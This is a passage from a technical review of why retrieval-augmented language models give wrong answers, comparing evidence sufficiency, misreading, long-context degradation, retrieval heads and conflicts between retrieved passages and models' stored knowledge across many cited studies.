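Raters can also disagree about sufficiency when nothing is wrong with the dataset. *Knowing What's Missing* (Jain and Garimella, 2025) gives the example of a question about how much Metallica earned from its 2004 tour. The passage says that the band's 2004 earnings rose to $43.1 million thanks to the tour. Across repeated runs, a model sometimes labeled the passage sufficient and sometimes labeled it insufficient on the grounds that the figure covered all of the band's earnings. The dataset counts the passage as sufficient, but that objection is reasonable.

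Other datasets are stricter about what counts as sufficient evidence. In one dataset, a passage says that private and public operators provide rail transport in the Australian state of Victoria, and the question is who owns the lines. Jain and Garimella's system inferred that the operators did, but the dataset's label was "insufficient". When the researchers told the system to reject inferences and require explicit statements, its accuracy on that dataset rose from 57.6% to 90.2%.

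They also repeated the rating method of Joren and colleagues with GPT-4o. It scored 84% on HotpotQA and 88% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but only 65% and 59% on two versions of MuSiQue. The labels may account for some of the low MuSiQue scores, because they assume that a question's gold passages are always sufficient to answer it. In the second version, about half the questions have all their gold passages. If the passages are insufficient for 55.4% of those questions, a perfect rater would score only about 72%.

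A newer model may apply a stricter standard for sufficient evidence than the one used to label the data. *Less but Sufficient* (2026) gave GPT-5 puzzles about family relationships in which the supplied facts were labeled sufficient. With reasoning on, GPT-5 declined to answer 74.0% of the puzzles that would be ambiguous in a real family, for instance because there might be step-parents. Declining those is defensible, but GPT-5 also declined 32.3% of the unambiguous puzzles, compared with 17.3% with reasoning off.

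### Right answers from insufficient passages

Joren and colleagues found that three large models from 2024 (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) correctly answered 35–62% of questions whose passages were insufficient. This suggests that insufficient passages do not cause all the errors, because if they did, models should fail whenever the passages fall short.

Some of these answers are guesses. A guess has even odds of being right when the question is yes-or-no or asks which of two bands has more members. Other answers come from the model's memory, which Joren and colleagues think is the main explanation. Jain and Garimella found that GPT-4o could answer more than half of the questions in HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA without any passages.

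A model can also combine a partial clue in the passages with what it learned in training. One question is who first voiced the character whose series includes *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. According to the passages, this is a video game and Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse, but the model has to supply the connection between the game and the character. This may be why models still answered many questions correctly after the team removed the ones that models could answer without passages.

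Rating errors may inflate the figure too. On the 115 pairs that people labelled, the same three models answered only 10–23% of the insufficient cases correctly. But those questions were chosen to depend on their passages, so memory would have helped less.

Insufficient passages can also make a model answer wrongly more often. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma, a smaller Google model, gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions when it had no passages and to 66.1% when it had insufficient ones. Without passages, it mostly declined to answer or answered correctly.

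### Wrong answers from sufficient passages

On MuSiQue, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o each correctly answered 83.4% of the questions with sufficient context. With insufficient context, Gemini answered 49.5% correctly and GPT-4o 61.4%. An estimated 55.4% of the questions had insufficient context, which implies that about four-fifths of the questions Gemini failed to answer correctly, and three-quarters of GPT-4o's, had insufficient passages. This is the best evidence for blaming the passages, though questions with poor passages may also be harder in other ways. For the smaller Gemma 2, which answered only 23.3% correctly even with sufficient context, about three-fifths of the questions it failed to answer correctly had insufficient passages.

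So a substantial number of errors remain. On the human-labelled pairs with sufficient context, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 14.3% wrongly and GPT-4o 12.7%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered only 3.2% wrongly but declined to answer another 11.1%.

All these models date from 2024, and later work changes the rates more than the pattern. Three open models, one from December 2024 and two from 2025, still answered nearly a fifth of Chu and colleagues' screened questions incorrectly. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 35 open-weight models and found that a model's ability to locate facts in a document only weakly predicted whether it would avoid inventing facts that weren't there. Rashtchian and Juan (2026) describe in *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* how Google now uses a sufficiency check to decide when a system should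 search again.

Joren and colleagues examined why answers were marked wrong despite sufficient context. Sometimes the passages contradicted the reference answer, so a model that followed them was marked wrong. In other cases the model had all the facts but failed to combine them or got the arithmetic wrong. They found it hard to tell what had caused a substantial number of the errors.

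## Reading as the cause: answers missed in the text

One explanation is that the model fails to extract an answer that is in the passage. Pandey makes the boldest case for this in a 2026 study of small models. Pandey asked each model 1,000 questions, half from Natural Questions and half from HotpotQA, first without any passages. Questions a model answered correctly counted as "known" for that model, and the rest as "unknown". The largest of the four models in the main test answered 18.5% of the questions correctly without passages.

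Then came the oracle condition. For each question, software searched 500,000 Wikipedia passages for one that contained the reference answer and put it at the top of the model's input. It found such a passage for 756 questions. These are the exact-match scores on them, in per cent:

| Model | Unknown questions, ordinary search | Unknown questions, oracle passage | Known questions, oracle passage |
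|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 360 million parameters | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 4.6 | 10.0 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 6.2 | 12.8 | 54.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 8.0 | 14.6 | 58.4 |

On unknown questions, even the 7-billion-parameter model failed more than 85% of the time with the answer in its input. The last column is stranger. By definition, each model scored 100% on its known questions without passages, so adding a passage that contained the answer cost the largest model about two in five of the answers it had already got right. (The zero for SmolLM2 means little, because that model knew only 11 answers.)

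Pandey used software to sort the 2,588 oracle failures by type. For the 7-billion model, 61% were irrelevant output, meaning text with no real overlap with the passage, and 24% were refusals. Answers that were right but wordy, or that matched only in part, made up 7–8%. The 3-billion model provides the examples. When asked which country the Jutland Peninsula is in, it described Jutland as a large body of water. Asked who wrote the music for *Phantom of the Opera*, it replied that it could not tell from the context. Asked who directed *Schindler's List*, it answered "Liam Neeson", the film's star. Most people would call this last type, picking a wrong name out of the passage, misreading, but it accounted for only 8% of the 3-billion model's failures.

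### Was the answer really there?

The weak point is how Pandey chose the oracle passages. Any passage containing the answer string qualified, even if it didn't state the fact. A passage that merely mentions Denmark would qualify for the Jutland question, and one containing the word "no" would qualify for any yes-or-no question whose answer is no.

The search results suggest that many matching passages mentioned the answer only in passing. The full set of passages covered only about 2% of English Wikipedia, yet the software found a match for 75.6% of the questions. The best ordinary search method put a passage containing the answer in its top 20 for only 22.9%. So for more than 500 questions, a method designed to find relevant text ranked every matching passage below at least 20 others. Search failures probably explain only some of these cases.

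If many of the passages were only passing mentions, a model given a passage about Danish football and a question about Jutland will naturally write something that doesn't overlap with the passage, and a model that replies "I cannot determine this from the context" may be right. These are the two biggest categories of failure, and together they make up 85% of the 7-billion-parameter model's failures. Pandey tested the passages by dropping the lowest-scoring 15%, which moved the results by at most a point, but this is a weak test if far more than 15% were passing mentions. The multi-hop questions also came with only one matching passage each, although most HotpotQA questions need two.

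Another limitation is that all four models ran in a compressed form that stores each parameter in 4 bits, which can reduce accuracy somewhat. Pandey also ran an uncompressed 8-billion-parameter model, Llama 3.1, and its score on 200 questions fell from 24.0% without passages to 17.5% with the best search method. But that model never received oracle passages, so its result is weak evidence about reading. The 85% figure is best treated as an upper limit on how often small models misread. Counting wordy and partial answers as right already lowers it to about 79%.

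Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, reach the opposite conclusion with much stronger models. They tested the models on 50 questions that each need facts from two to four news articles. In one condition, the model got all the needed articles mixed with 20 others, about 241,000 characters in total. GPT-5 answered 86% correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 82% and Gemini 3 Flash 78%. In the other, the model got the ten best-matching chunks from a search over 609 articles, and the scores fell to 60%, 48% and 44%. Those chunks held at least one needed fact for 82% of the questions, but all the needed facts for only 19%.

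The sample is so small that each question is worth two percentage points, and Banerjee and colleagues point out that the search covers different pools of text in the two conditions, so the gap isn't a clean measure of search failure. Still, these models answered most questions correctly once they had the articles. They got 14–22% wrong even with every gold article, and poor reading could explain those errors.

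### Questions that share no words with the evidence

In a common test of long inputs, researchers hide one sentence (the "needle") in a long irrelevant text and ask about it. Strong models get nearly perfect scores, but the question usually repeats words from the needle, so the model can find the needle by matching those words.

Adobe Research's *NoLiMa*, a test first published in 2025, removes most of that help. The text might contain the sentence "Then Stuart mentioned that he has been vegan for years", and the question is which character cannot eat Brandade. The sentence and the question have no important word in common. To connect them, the model has to know that Brandade is a fish dish and that vegans don't eat fish. GPT-4o scored 99.3% on short texts but 69.7% on texts of 32,000 tokens. At that length, ten of the twelve models in the original test fell below half of their short-text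 scores.

Newer models lost less accuracy as texts grew longer, but their scores still fell. In results that Adobe Research added in 2025, GPT-4.1 scored 97.0% on short texts, 79.8% at 32,000 tokens and 64.7% at 128,000. On the ten hardest pairs of question and sentence, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 fell from 100% to 58.5% at 32,000 tokens, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 99.1% to 58.6%.

Banerjee and colleagues extended the test to a million characters in 2026 and had models give the line numbers of their evidence. In one version they added a second sentence that states the linking fact. Gemini 3 Flash cited the first sentence 99.5% of the time and GPT-5 95.1%. The rate was 78.5% for the open model GLM-5.2, 64.6% for Sonnet 4.5 and 26.1% for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. Citations of the second sentence are harder to interpret, because a model that learned what is in Brandade during training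 doesn't need it. On this test, the lack of shared words had largely stopped being an obstacle for the best models but remained a serious one for others in use at the same time.

### Long inputs and evidence the model can recite

A model could also find the evidence and then fail to use it. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to separate this failure from a failure to find the evidence. They used short problems in maths, general knowledge and coding, plus a simple task in which the model reads the values of 50 variables and adds up three of them. They put the facts at the start of the input, the question at the end, and irrelevant essays in between. In a separate run, they had the model recite the facts and the question, and gave credit only if every token was right.

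With 30,000 tokens of input, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, about as many as with short inputs. But its accuracy in solving them fell by 24.2%.

The essays might have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. In their example, the model is given x1 = 100, x2 = x1, and x3 = x2 + 46, and has to find x3. Without filler, it answered 146. With 25,000 spaces before the question, it wrote that x2 equals x1, so x2 is also 100. Three steps later, it wrote that it did not have the value of x2 and concluded that x3 could not be determined.

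They then blocked all attention to the filler. Attention is the process by which a language model weights earlier tokens to work out each new one, so the model could now use only the facts and the question, as in the short version, except that their position numbers were 30,000 apart. Llama's score on the adding task still fell from 97% to 47%, and its score on school maths problems from 86.1% to 66.5%.

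Perfect recitation doesn't prove that a model also retrieved the facts properly while solving the problem. The blocking experiment largely addresses this, since the model had nothing else to attend to. But an input with 30,000 blocked tokens is unlike anything in ordinary training, and some of the drop may come from that. Du and colleagues suspect that the cause lies in which positions models see most during training.

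The larger commercial models of the time were much steadier. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 got the adding task right every time, even with 30,000 spaces. On the maths problems, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points and Gemini gained 6.2. The researchers did not measure recitation for these models, so the central comparison, between reciting the text and answering from it, can't be made for them.

These results count against the narrow form of the reading explanation. In the example with the spaces, evidence extraction worked, because the model copied out every fact it needed. The model went wrong a few lines later, when it used those facts. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) offers one possible reason why length would cause this, which is that models reason less when the input is longer. It found that a few hundred tokens of irrelevant text could shorten Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%, and longer inputs could shorten it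 by 50%. On 30 olympiad maths problems, accuracy fell mostly on the medium and hard ones.

Longer text also lowers accuracy on questions about real stories. For *NOVELHOPQA*, Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write questions from one to four paragraphs of a novel. They gave seven models just those paragraphs and kept only the questions that all seven answered correctly. When the same paragraphs were inside a 64,000-token excerpt, the models averaged 86% on one-hop questions and 74% on four-hop questions. At 128,000 tokens, the averages were 82% and 69%. Some of these errors may not be misreading, because a question that is clear next to its own paragraph can become ambiguous when the rest of the novel is there.

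More hops also require more reasoning, and in many tests they add more text. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) separated the two effects by holding input length fixed while varying the number of proof steps. Longer inputs and longer proofs lowered accuracy by comparable amounts.

### Position and look-alike text

The position of the evidence in the input used to matter a great deal. "Lost in the Middle" (2023) gave GPT-3.5 a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer. Moving that document from the beginning or end of the input to the middle could lower the model's accuracy by more than 20 points.

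This effect has shrunk. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 20 documents and newer models in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*. The gap between the best and worst positions in English was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 6.8 for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B. Most models still did slightly better when the right document came first or last, and the gaps were often larger in Arabic and Spanish. Models that reason at length before answering varied less across positions. However, Li and colleagues picked the other 19 documents at random, so few would have looked like the right one.

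*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that a passage's position matters little in practical RAG. Real searches return documents that resemble each other, and the misleading ones move up and down the ranking too, so a favoured position helps them as often as it helps the right passage.

Look-alike text can also sharply reduce accuracy in other settings. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a school maths problem among other maths problems that came with solutions. The small model Qwen 2.5-7B solved 90% of the target problems when they came last in an 8,000-token input and 4% when they were in the middle. At 64,000 tokens, MiMo-v2-Flash fell from 96% to 8% between the same two positions. Most of the four newer models barely changed in this version, but all four lost between 16 and 56 percentage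 points when the surrounding problems came without solutions.

When the target problem was in the middle, 76% of the five older models' wrong answers matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems. That would be like answering "Bergen" because Brandt's place of death appeared nearby. But Zhang and colleagues moved the whole task, including the question, so a model with many problems in front of it may have answered the wrong one. When they added a second copy of the target problem at the end of an 8,000-token input, all nine models returned to within 4 points of their normal scores. In RAG, the question normally has a fixed place, so the experiment is better evidence of confusion between similar items than of missed evidence.

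### Answers the text implies

Some questions have answers that the passages imply but don't state. In the invented passages about the Varnholm Library, the architect Marta Lindqvist worked in Oslo and died in Gothenburg in 1957, and the builder Oskar Brandt died in Bergen in 1949. Suppose passage B also gives Lindqvist's dates of birth and death, 3 November 1889 and 12 March 1957.

| Question | What the model has to do | Answer | An easy mistake |
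|---|---|---|---|
| Who died first, the architect or the builder? | Find both years and compare them | Oskar Brandt | Lindqvist, whose date comes first in the input |
| How many of the two died in Norway? | Check each place of death, knowing that Bergen is in Norway and Gothenburg in Sweden | 1 | 2, counting Oslo, where Lindqvist only worked |
| How old was the architect when she died? | Subtract 1889 from 1957, then take off a year because she died before her birthday | 67 | 68 |
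| Did the two die in the same city? | Compare Gothenburg with Bergen | No | "Yes", though a pure guess is right half the time |

Looking for the right kind of word next to the right name is not enough to find any of the four answers. The first comes closest, since the name is in the text, but identifying it requires the comparison. If the passages gave only the years, they would not settle the age question, because she could have been 67 or 68.

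Leung and colleagues found errors of this kind in their RAG system. When asked which of two companies had reduced its liabilities more, the model named the right one but gave the amount as $50 million instead of $30 million, because it had wrongly added two figures from the text. A scorer that checked only the company's name would have missed the mistake. When asked what sentences two defendants had received, the model gave one correctly but, for the other, reported a right to appeal within 30 days instead of the five-year sentence.

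Counting seems to be especially hard when the model has to answer without writing out any reasoning. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) had a Qwen model and a Gemma model count the items of a given category in a long input. Without written reasoning, Qwen was right 25% of the time and Gemma 29%. When they wrote out the items as they went, Qwen got the next item right in about 95% of cases and Gemma in 69%. The two measures are different, since naming the next item is easier than getting a whole count right. But Qwen's result suggests that it could find the items and had more trouble keeping a tally without writing anything down.

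Whether these are reading errors depends partly on the definition. A model that answers "Lindqvist" may have missed Brandt's year of death, which is a reading error, or it may have read both years correctly and wrongly picked the later one, which is a comparison error. The answer is the same either way, so a researcher has to look at the trace or ask for the two years separately to tell which error occurred.

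### The parts of a model that copy

Researchers have also studied how reading works inside the model. Each layer of a language model contains multiple attention heads, small units that determine how much the model draws on each earlier token when producing the next one. Some of these, called retrieval heads, copy from the input, and the token they weight most heavily is the one the model writes next. They are unrelated to the search engine that finds the passages.

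To find them, researchers hide an answer in a long text, ask for it, and watch each head while the model writes. As *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) explains, a head's score is the share of the answer's tokens that it copied:

retrieval score of a head = answer tokens copied by the head / all tokens in the answer

Switching off the heads with high scores can destroy a model's ability to look things up. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) reports that switching off 87 such heads in the open model OLMo-2 cut its accuracy at finding a hidden fact from 100% to zero. Switching off 87 other heads at random changed nothing. In Qwen2.5, switching off 58 high-scoring heads lowered accuracy from 100% to 58%, so other parts of that model could evidently still find the fact some of the time.

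The effect also appears in a more practical task. In *Mechanistic Attention Guidance for Agent Memory Refinement* (2026), agents performed better when given records of earlier attempts at a task. Switching off the ten highest-scoring heads in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model removed much of that improvement, while switching off ten random heads made little difference.

The effect of switching off retrieval heads is less clear in ordinary question answering. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) switched off 15 heads at a time in a Qwen2.5 model of the same size and measured token F1 on questions about passages in three languages. The average was 17.5 with all heads working, 16.4 without the retrieval heads and 16.3 without 15 random ones. Switching off a different group, which the paper calls retrieval-transition heads, lowered the average to 12.6.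 The scores were low even with all heads working, which left little room for a clear difference.

One likely reason for the mixed results is that the score counts only word-for-word copying. A head that helps the model connect "vegan" with a fish dish, or two dates with an age of 67, copies nothing, so it gets no credit. The knock-out experiments show that some models need these heads to repeat a fact from the input, but not that failures in these heads cause an intact model's wrong answers. To test that, researchers would have to compare the heads' activity on similar questions that the model gets right and wrong.

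## Memory as the cause: stored facts that override the text

A model can also read a passage correctly and still answer with something it learned in training. According to the memory explanation, the model has two candidate answers, one from the passage and one from its parametric memory, and the remembered one scores higher. The problem should be worst for facts that have changed, such as who runs a company, because the model may have seen the old answer many times in training and the new one only once, in its input.

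### Swapping the answer inside the passage

To test whether stored facts override the text, researchers need passages that contradict what a model has learned. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took questions whose answer was a name, date or number and replaced that answer throughout the gold passage with another of the same type. For a question about whom the United States fought in the First World War, the altered passage says that it declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. A model that relies on the passage should answer "Taiwan", but theirs answered "Germany".

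They kept only the questions that the reader had answered correctly from the original passage, and summarised the results with a memorisation ratio:

memorisation ratio = original answers / (original answers + substitute answers)

If a reader gives the original answer 20 times in 100, the substitute 50 times and something else 30 times, the ratio is 20/(20 + 50), or 0.29. The ratio excludes answers that match neither, which were common in the experiment. A reader trained on Natural Questions kept the original answer in up to 20% of cases, and one trained on news questions in up to 75%. Among readers with 60 million to 11 billion parameters, larger ones had higher ratios.

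Some of this came from how the team trained the readers. Each training question came with a single passage chosen by a search engine, and when that passage lacked the answer, the reader could only learn to answer from memory. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, a 2022 reply, found that readers seldom relied on memory when their search engine usually found the answer. Swapping names also made the answer harder to find in some passages. People picked out the intended answer in 82% of the altered passages, compared with 91% of the originals.

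### The same test on current models

Jeripity Venkata (2026) ran a similar test in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, using five recent models and 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. In the first version, each question followed one false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director. In the second, the model answered from memory before seeing the false sentence, which was introduced as a new source that disagreed. In the third, which used 100 of the questions, the instructions warned that the document might contain errors and told the model to use its own knowledge. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model adopted the false answer.

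| Model | False sentence alone | After the model had answered | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 50.6 |

The first column is hard to reconcile with the memory explanation. Three of the most widely used models almost always followed a single contradicting sentence. Not knowing the answers doesn't fully explain this. GPT-5.5 answered 62% of the questions correctly without any document, and in a version of the test that included its earlier answer, it followed the false sentence as often on the questions it had answered correctly as on the rest.

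Memory mattered more once a model had committed to an answer. In the second version, GPT-5.5 gave way on 94.6% of questions about obscure subjects and 71.0% of those about famous ones. DeepSeek's figure was low partly because it hedged, giving neither answer about a quarter of the time. Llama was the only model that often resisted a lone sentence. Some of the claims it resisted were absurd, such as the claim that an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE was the father of the American senator Rand Paul.

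Smaller or older open models rely on memory more often. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 of them prompts like "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". On average, the models gave the remembered answer for 30% of capitals and 58% of official languages, but only 7% of company founders, partly because the smaller ones had never learned who the founders were. Among these models, the larger ones generally relied on memory more, as in 2021. But rewording the question could change a model's rate by dozens of percentage points, so a result from one prompt is weak evidence of how a model behaves in general. Replacing the false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made the false answer more likely in all 31 models.

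Even a strong model's own knowledge can also interfere when a passage is hard to believe. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) told models to ignore their own beliefs and answer multiple-choice questions from the passage alone. Some passages contradicted the model's beliefs with a silly claim, such as that a dance party made the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with passages like these than with passages that agreed with its beliefs, though few passages in an ordinary document collection are that strange.

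### Facts that changed after training

When a real passage contradicts what a model knows, the passage is usually right and the model's knowledge is out of date, so invented contradictions are a poor guide to real ones. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff reported for any model they tested, including athletes' clubs, company revenues, executives' jobs, deaths and new clauses in drug labels.

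The first test used GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, with its normal live web search. One prompt gave the date as 8 August 2026 and asked whether it was accurate that Alex Chriss is the CEO of PayPal. Luna ran one search, got 18 results and opened none of them. It replied that the claim was accurate and cited PayPal's own website, although Enrique Lores had replaced Chriss on 1 March.

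Luna opened no page in 53.6% of its live sessions. To compare models fairly, the team then saved a list of ten search results for nearly every fact and gave the same lists to Luna and six open-weight set-ups. Each result had a title, an address and a snippet, and the models could open pages to read the full text. Every list included the page with the current answer.

Without search, Luna answered only 23.3% of open questions correctly, while the seven set-ups scored between 85.8% and 95.4% with the saved search results. The model's answer was more often out of date when it had read only snippets (6.4%) than when it cited a page it had opened (1.3%). For the open models on sports questions, the figures were 20.2% and 2.1%.

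Walters and colleagues also checked the citations, and called one unfaithful if the cited page contradicted the answer. This test is simpler than that of Wallat and colleagues because it does not check whether the page influenced the answer. Citations were unfaithful in 6.4% of snippet-only cases and 2.3% of cases where the model cited an opened page. Most unfaithful citations accompanied outdated answers. When the team asked for sources, the cited page contradicted 27 of 33 outdated answers, so a reader who clicked on the link would usually have caught the mistake. The cited page contradicted only 6 of 694 current answers.

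These comparisons don't prove that opening the page prevents errors. The smallest model, qwen3-8b, skipped the pages most often (76.0% of the time) and was the least accurate, so some of the gap may come from weaker models reading less. The team therefore ran a more direct test, using claims that 50 athletes still played for clubs they had left in 2026. The table shows how often three models endorsed the outdated claims. The totals vary because the models sometimes returned empty replies.

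| Model | No evidence | List of search results | Wikipedia page in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-31b | 25/50 | 14/50 | 0/50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5/30 | 11/47 | 1/50 |
| qwen3-8b | 1/50 | 16/49 | 8/49 |

Giving the models the right page nearly eliminated the error in two of the three. gemma-4-31b opened no page in any of its 14 failures with the search results. Its results fit the idea that a model answers from memory when it hasn't read the evidence, which is different from memory overriding evidence the model has read.

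The row for qwen3-8b doesn't fit either idea well. It endorsed the old claim once without evidence, 16 times with search results and 8 times with the correct page. The old club's name appeared in the snippets for 33 of 47 sports facts, so the model may have taken the outdated answer from the web and not from memory. The same could be true of the PayPal answer, since the page that Luna cited was an outdated article. An athlete's Wikipedia page also lists former clubs, and a small model could pick the wrong one. (Its single endorsement without evidence doesn't show that it had forgotten the old clubs, because the models were free to reply that they could not verify a claim.)

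Models also seem to fail sometimes because they lose track of the question while reading. In a different task, they had to find the one outdated line in a list of facts. When the team repeated the full prompt after each page a model opened, the models corrected 41 of 157 earlier failures, though they might have corrected some of those on any second attempt.

### Two clubs, layer by layer

The best place to look for two answers actually competing is in the failures that remain when the page is in the prompt. A language model processes its input in a series of layers, and the last one produces a score for every possible next token. A technique called the logit lens converts the model's internal state at an earlier layer into the same kind of scores, as if the model had stopped there. Walters and colleagues used it and a newer variant to follow the old and new club through the layers of three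 models.

Each model received two prompts about a player, identical except that one included his current Wikipedia page. Both began with a list of facts about him, the first of which named his old club, and ended with an unfinished sentence such as "Anthony Gordon plays for". Gordon had moved from Newcastle United to Barcelona. Adding his page raised Barcelona's score in qwen3-8b by 15.59 near the end of the network and lowered Newcastle's by 5.96, and the model answered "Barcelona".

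In the 13 cases where qwen3-8b still answered with the old club, the new club typically led at first in the upper layers, but the old one overtook it in the last few. The page had a weaker effect in these cases than in the successful ones, raising the new club's score by an average of 3.42 rather than 9.46 and lowering the old club's by 2.41 rather than 7.39. The same crossover appeared in gpt-oss-20b. In gemma-4-31b, the old club led throughout, and the page barely lowered its score.

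The crossover is evidence against the simplest version of the reading explanation, because there would be no reason for Barcelona to rank first at any layer if the model had missed the sentence about it. But the crossover doesn't prove that the old club's late rise causes the wrong answer. Walters and colleagues observed the scores without changing anything in the model, and the rise might be a by-product of whatever determines the answer elsewhere in the network. To test whether the rise causes the error, researchers would have to weaken the old club's signal in the late layers and see whether the answer changed.

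The prompts are also a problem because both state that the player belongs to his old club, so the model could be choosing between two pieces of text, with memory playing little part. Fouilhé and colleagues avoided this in their test with capitals, where the right city could come only from memory. They too found that the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network, but they did not compare successes with failures.

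### Subtracting what the model remembers

If memory does pull the answer the wrong way, one remedy is to measure the pull and subtract it. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed a method called context-aware decoding. For each token of the answer, the model computes its scores, or logits, twice, once with the passage in the input and once without it. The software then combines them:

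adjusted logit = (1 + a) × logit with the passage − a × logit without it

The number *a* sets the strength of the correction, and at zero the model answers as usual. Suppose that a passage names Barcelona as a player's new club, but the model remembers Newcastle. With *a* = 0.5 and some invented logits, the calculation goes like this:

| Candidate | With the passage | Without it | Adjusted logit |
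|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona (new) | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.75 |
| Newcastle (old) | 2.2 | 2.5 | 1.5 × 2.2 − 0.5 × 2.5 = 2.05 |

Without the correction, Newcastle wins by 2.2 to 2.0, even though the passage moved both scores in the right direction. The correction moves each score further in the same direction, by half the original change. Barcelona gained 1.5 from the passage, so it gains another 0.75, while Newcastle lost 0.3 and loses another 0.15. If these were the only two candidates, Barcelona's probability would rise from 45% to 67%. Any *a* above about 0.11 would change the answer in this example.

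Shi and colleagues gave the early model LLaMA a document stating that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022. Asked how many times Argentina had won, the model still answered "Two". On the swapped-name questions of Longpre and colleagues, their method with *a* = 1 raised the exact-match score of the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA from 9.6% to 37.7%, but the model still failed on most of the questions. An 11-billion-parameter model that already followed instructions well gained only 4.1 points, and lost 3 points on the original questions.

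The method also doubles the computation because it runs the model twice, as *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) points out. Developers can't use it with commercial models that return only text.

### When the passage is wrong

The more serious objection is that the formula favors the passage even when the passage is wrong. If the player in the example had never left Newcastle and the passage were mistaken, the same arithmetic would turn a right answer into a wrong one.

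*From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave four open models questions that each could reliably answer from memory, along with a passage containing a false answer. The models scored only 1.0–5.3% by exact match, so they were following the false passages nearly every time. With context-aware decoding, all four scored below 1%. When a passage named Lyon as the capital of France, none of the four answered "Paris". At least in these models, false passages overrode correct memory much more often than the memory explanation suggests.

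Context-aware decoding also hurt accuracy when the passages were right. It lowered the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3's score on Natural Questions from 31.6% to 14.8%, whereas Shi and colleagues had found gains on that dataset with most of their older models. Some of the loss came from how the answers were worded. Asked which country has the most pyramids, Llama copied a whole sentence about Sudan when a single word would have matched the reference answer, and a Qwen model shortened "Alexander Fleming" to "Alexander".

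Jiang and colleagues propose a method that can shift a model's answer towards either the passage or its memory. At each token, it compares the model's confidence in its top choice with and without the passage. If the passage raises that confidence, the method gives the passage more weight, and otherwise it gives memory more weight. This raised scores with false passages to between 16% and 33%, with little loss on most of the other tests. The models still followed most of the false passages, since a false statement can make a model just as confident as a true one.

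Commercial models have also been easy to mislead. In *ClashEval* (2024), GPT-4o followed a wrong passage 60.8% of the time when its own answer was right, and Claude Opus did so 31.3% of the time. Sun and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 questions it was supposed to answer from its own knowledge and added a passage as a distraction. The model scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it with an implausible claim, and 33.7% when the contradicting claim was plausible.

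Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested whether models give more weight to a passage from a reliable source, as a sensible reader would. They asked 13 models, including GPT-5, questions with numerical answers, then told them that a named news site gave a certain figure and asked again. The figure was either correct or off by a factor of two or three, and the 132 sites ranged from trustworthy to disreputable.

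The models changed their answers by about the same amount whichever site they were told about. The size of the change had a correlation of 0.03 with the site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. Newer and larger models kept more of their correct answers, with GPT-5 keeping 92%, but they were no better at telling good sources from bad ones.

Ignorance of which sites are reliable explains only part of this. When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked the models to rate each site before answering, the ratings correlated at 0.41 with the sites' real reliability. The size of the models' changes then correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings, but only at 0.09 with real reliability. So the models often misjudged the sites, and they followed their own judgments only moderately.

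Stating a source's reliability doesn't solve the problem either. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two reasoning models multiple-choice questions with a hint from a "predictor" and stated how often the predictor was right. With four options, a predictor that is right 25% of the time provides no information, and one that is never right rules out the option it names. Both models shifted towards the hinted option even when the stated accuracy was 0%.

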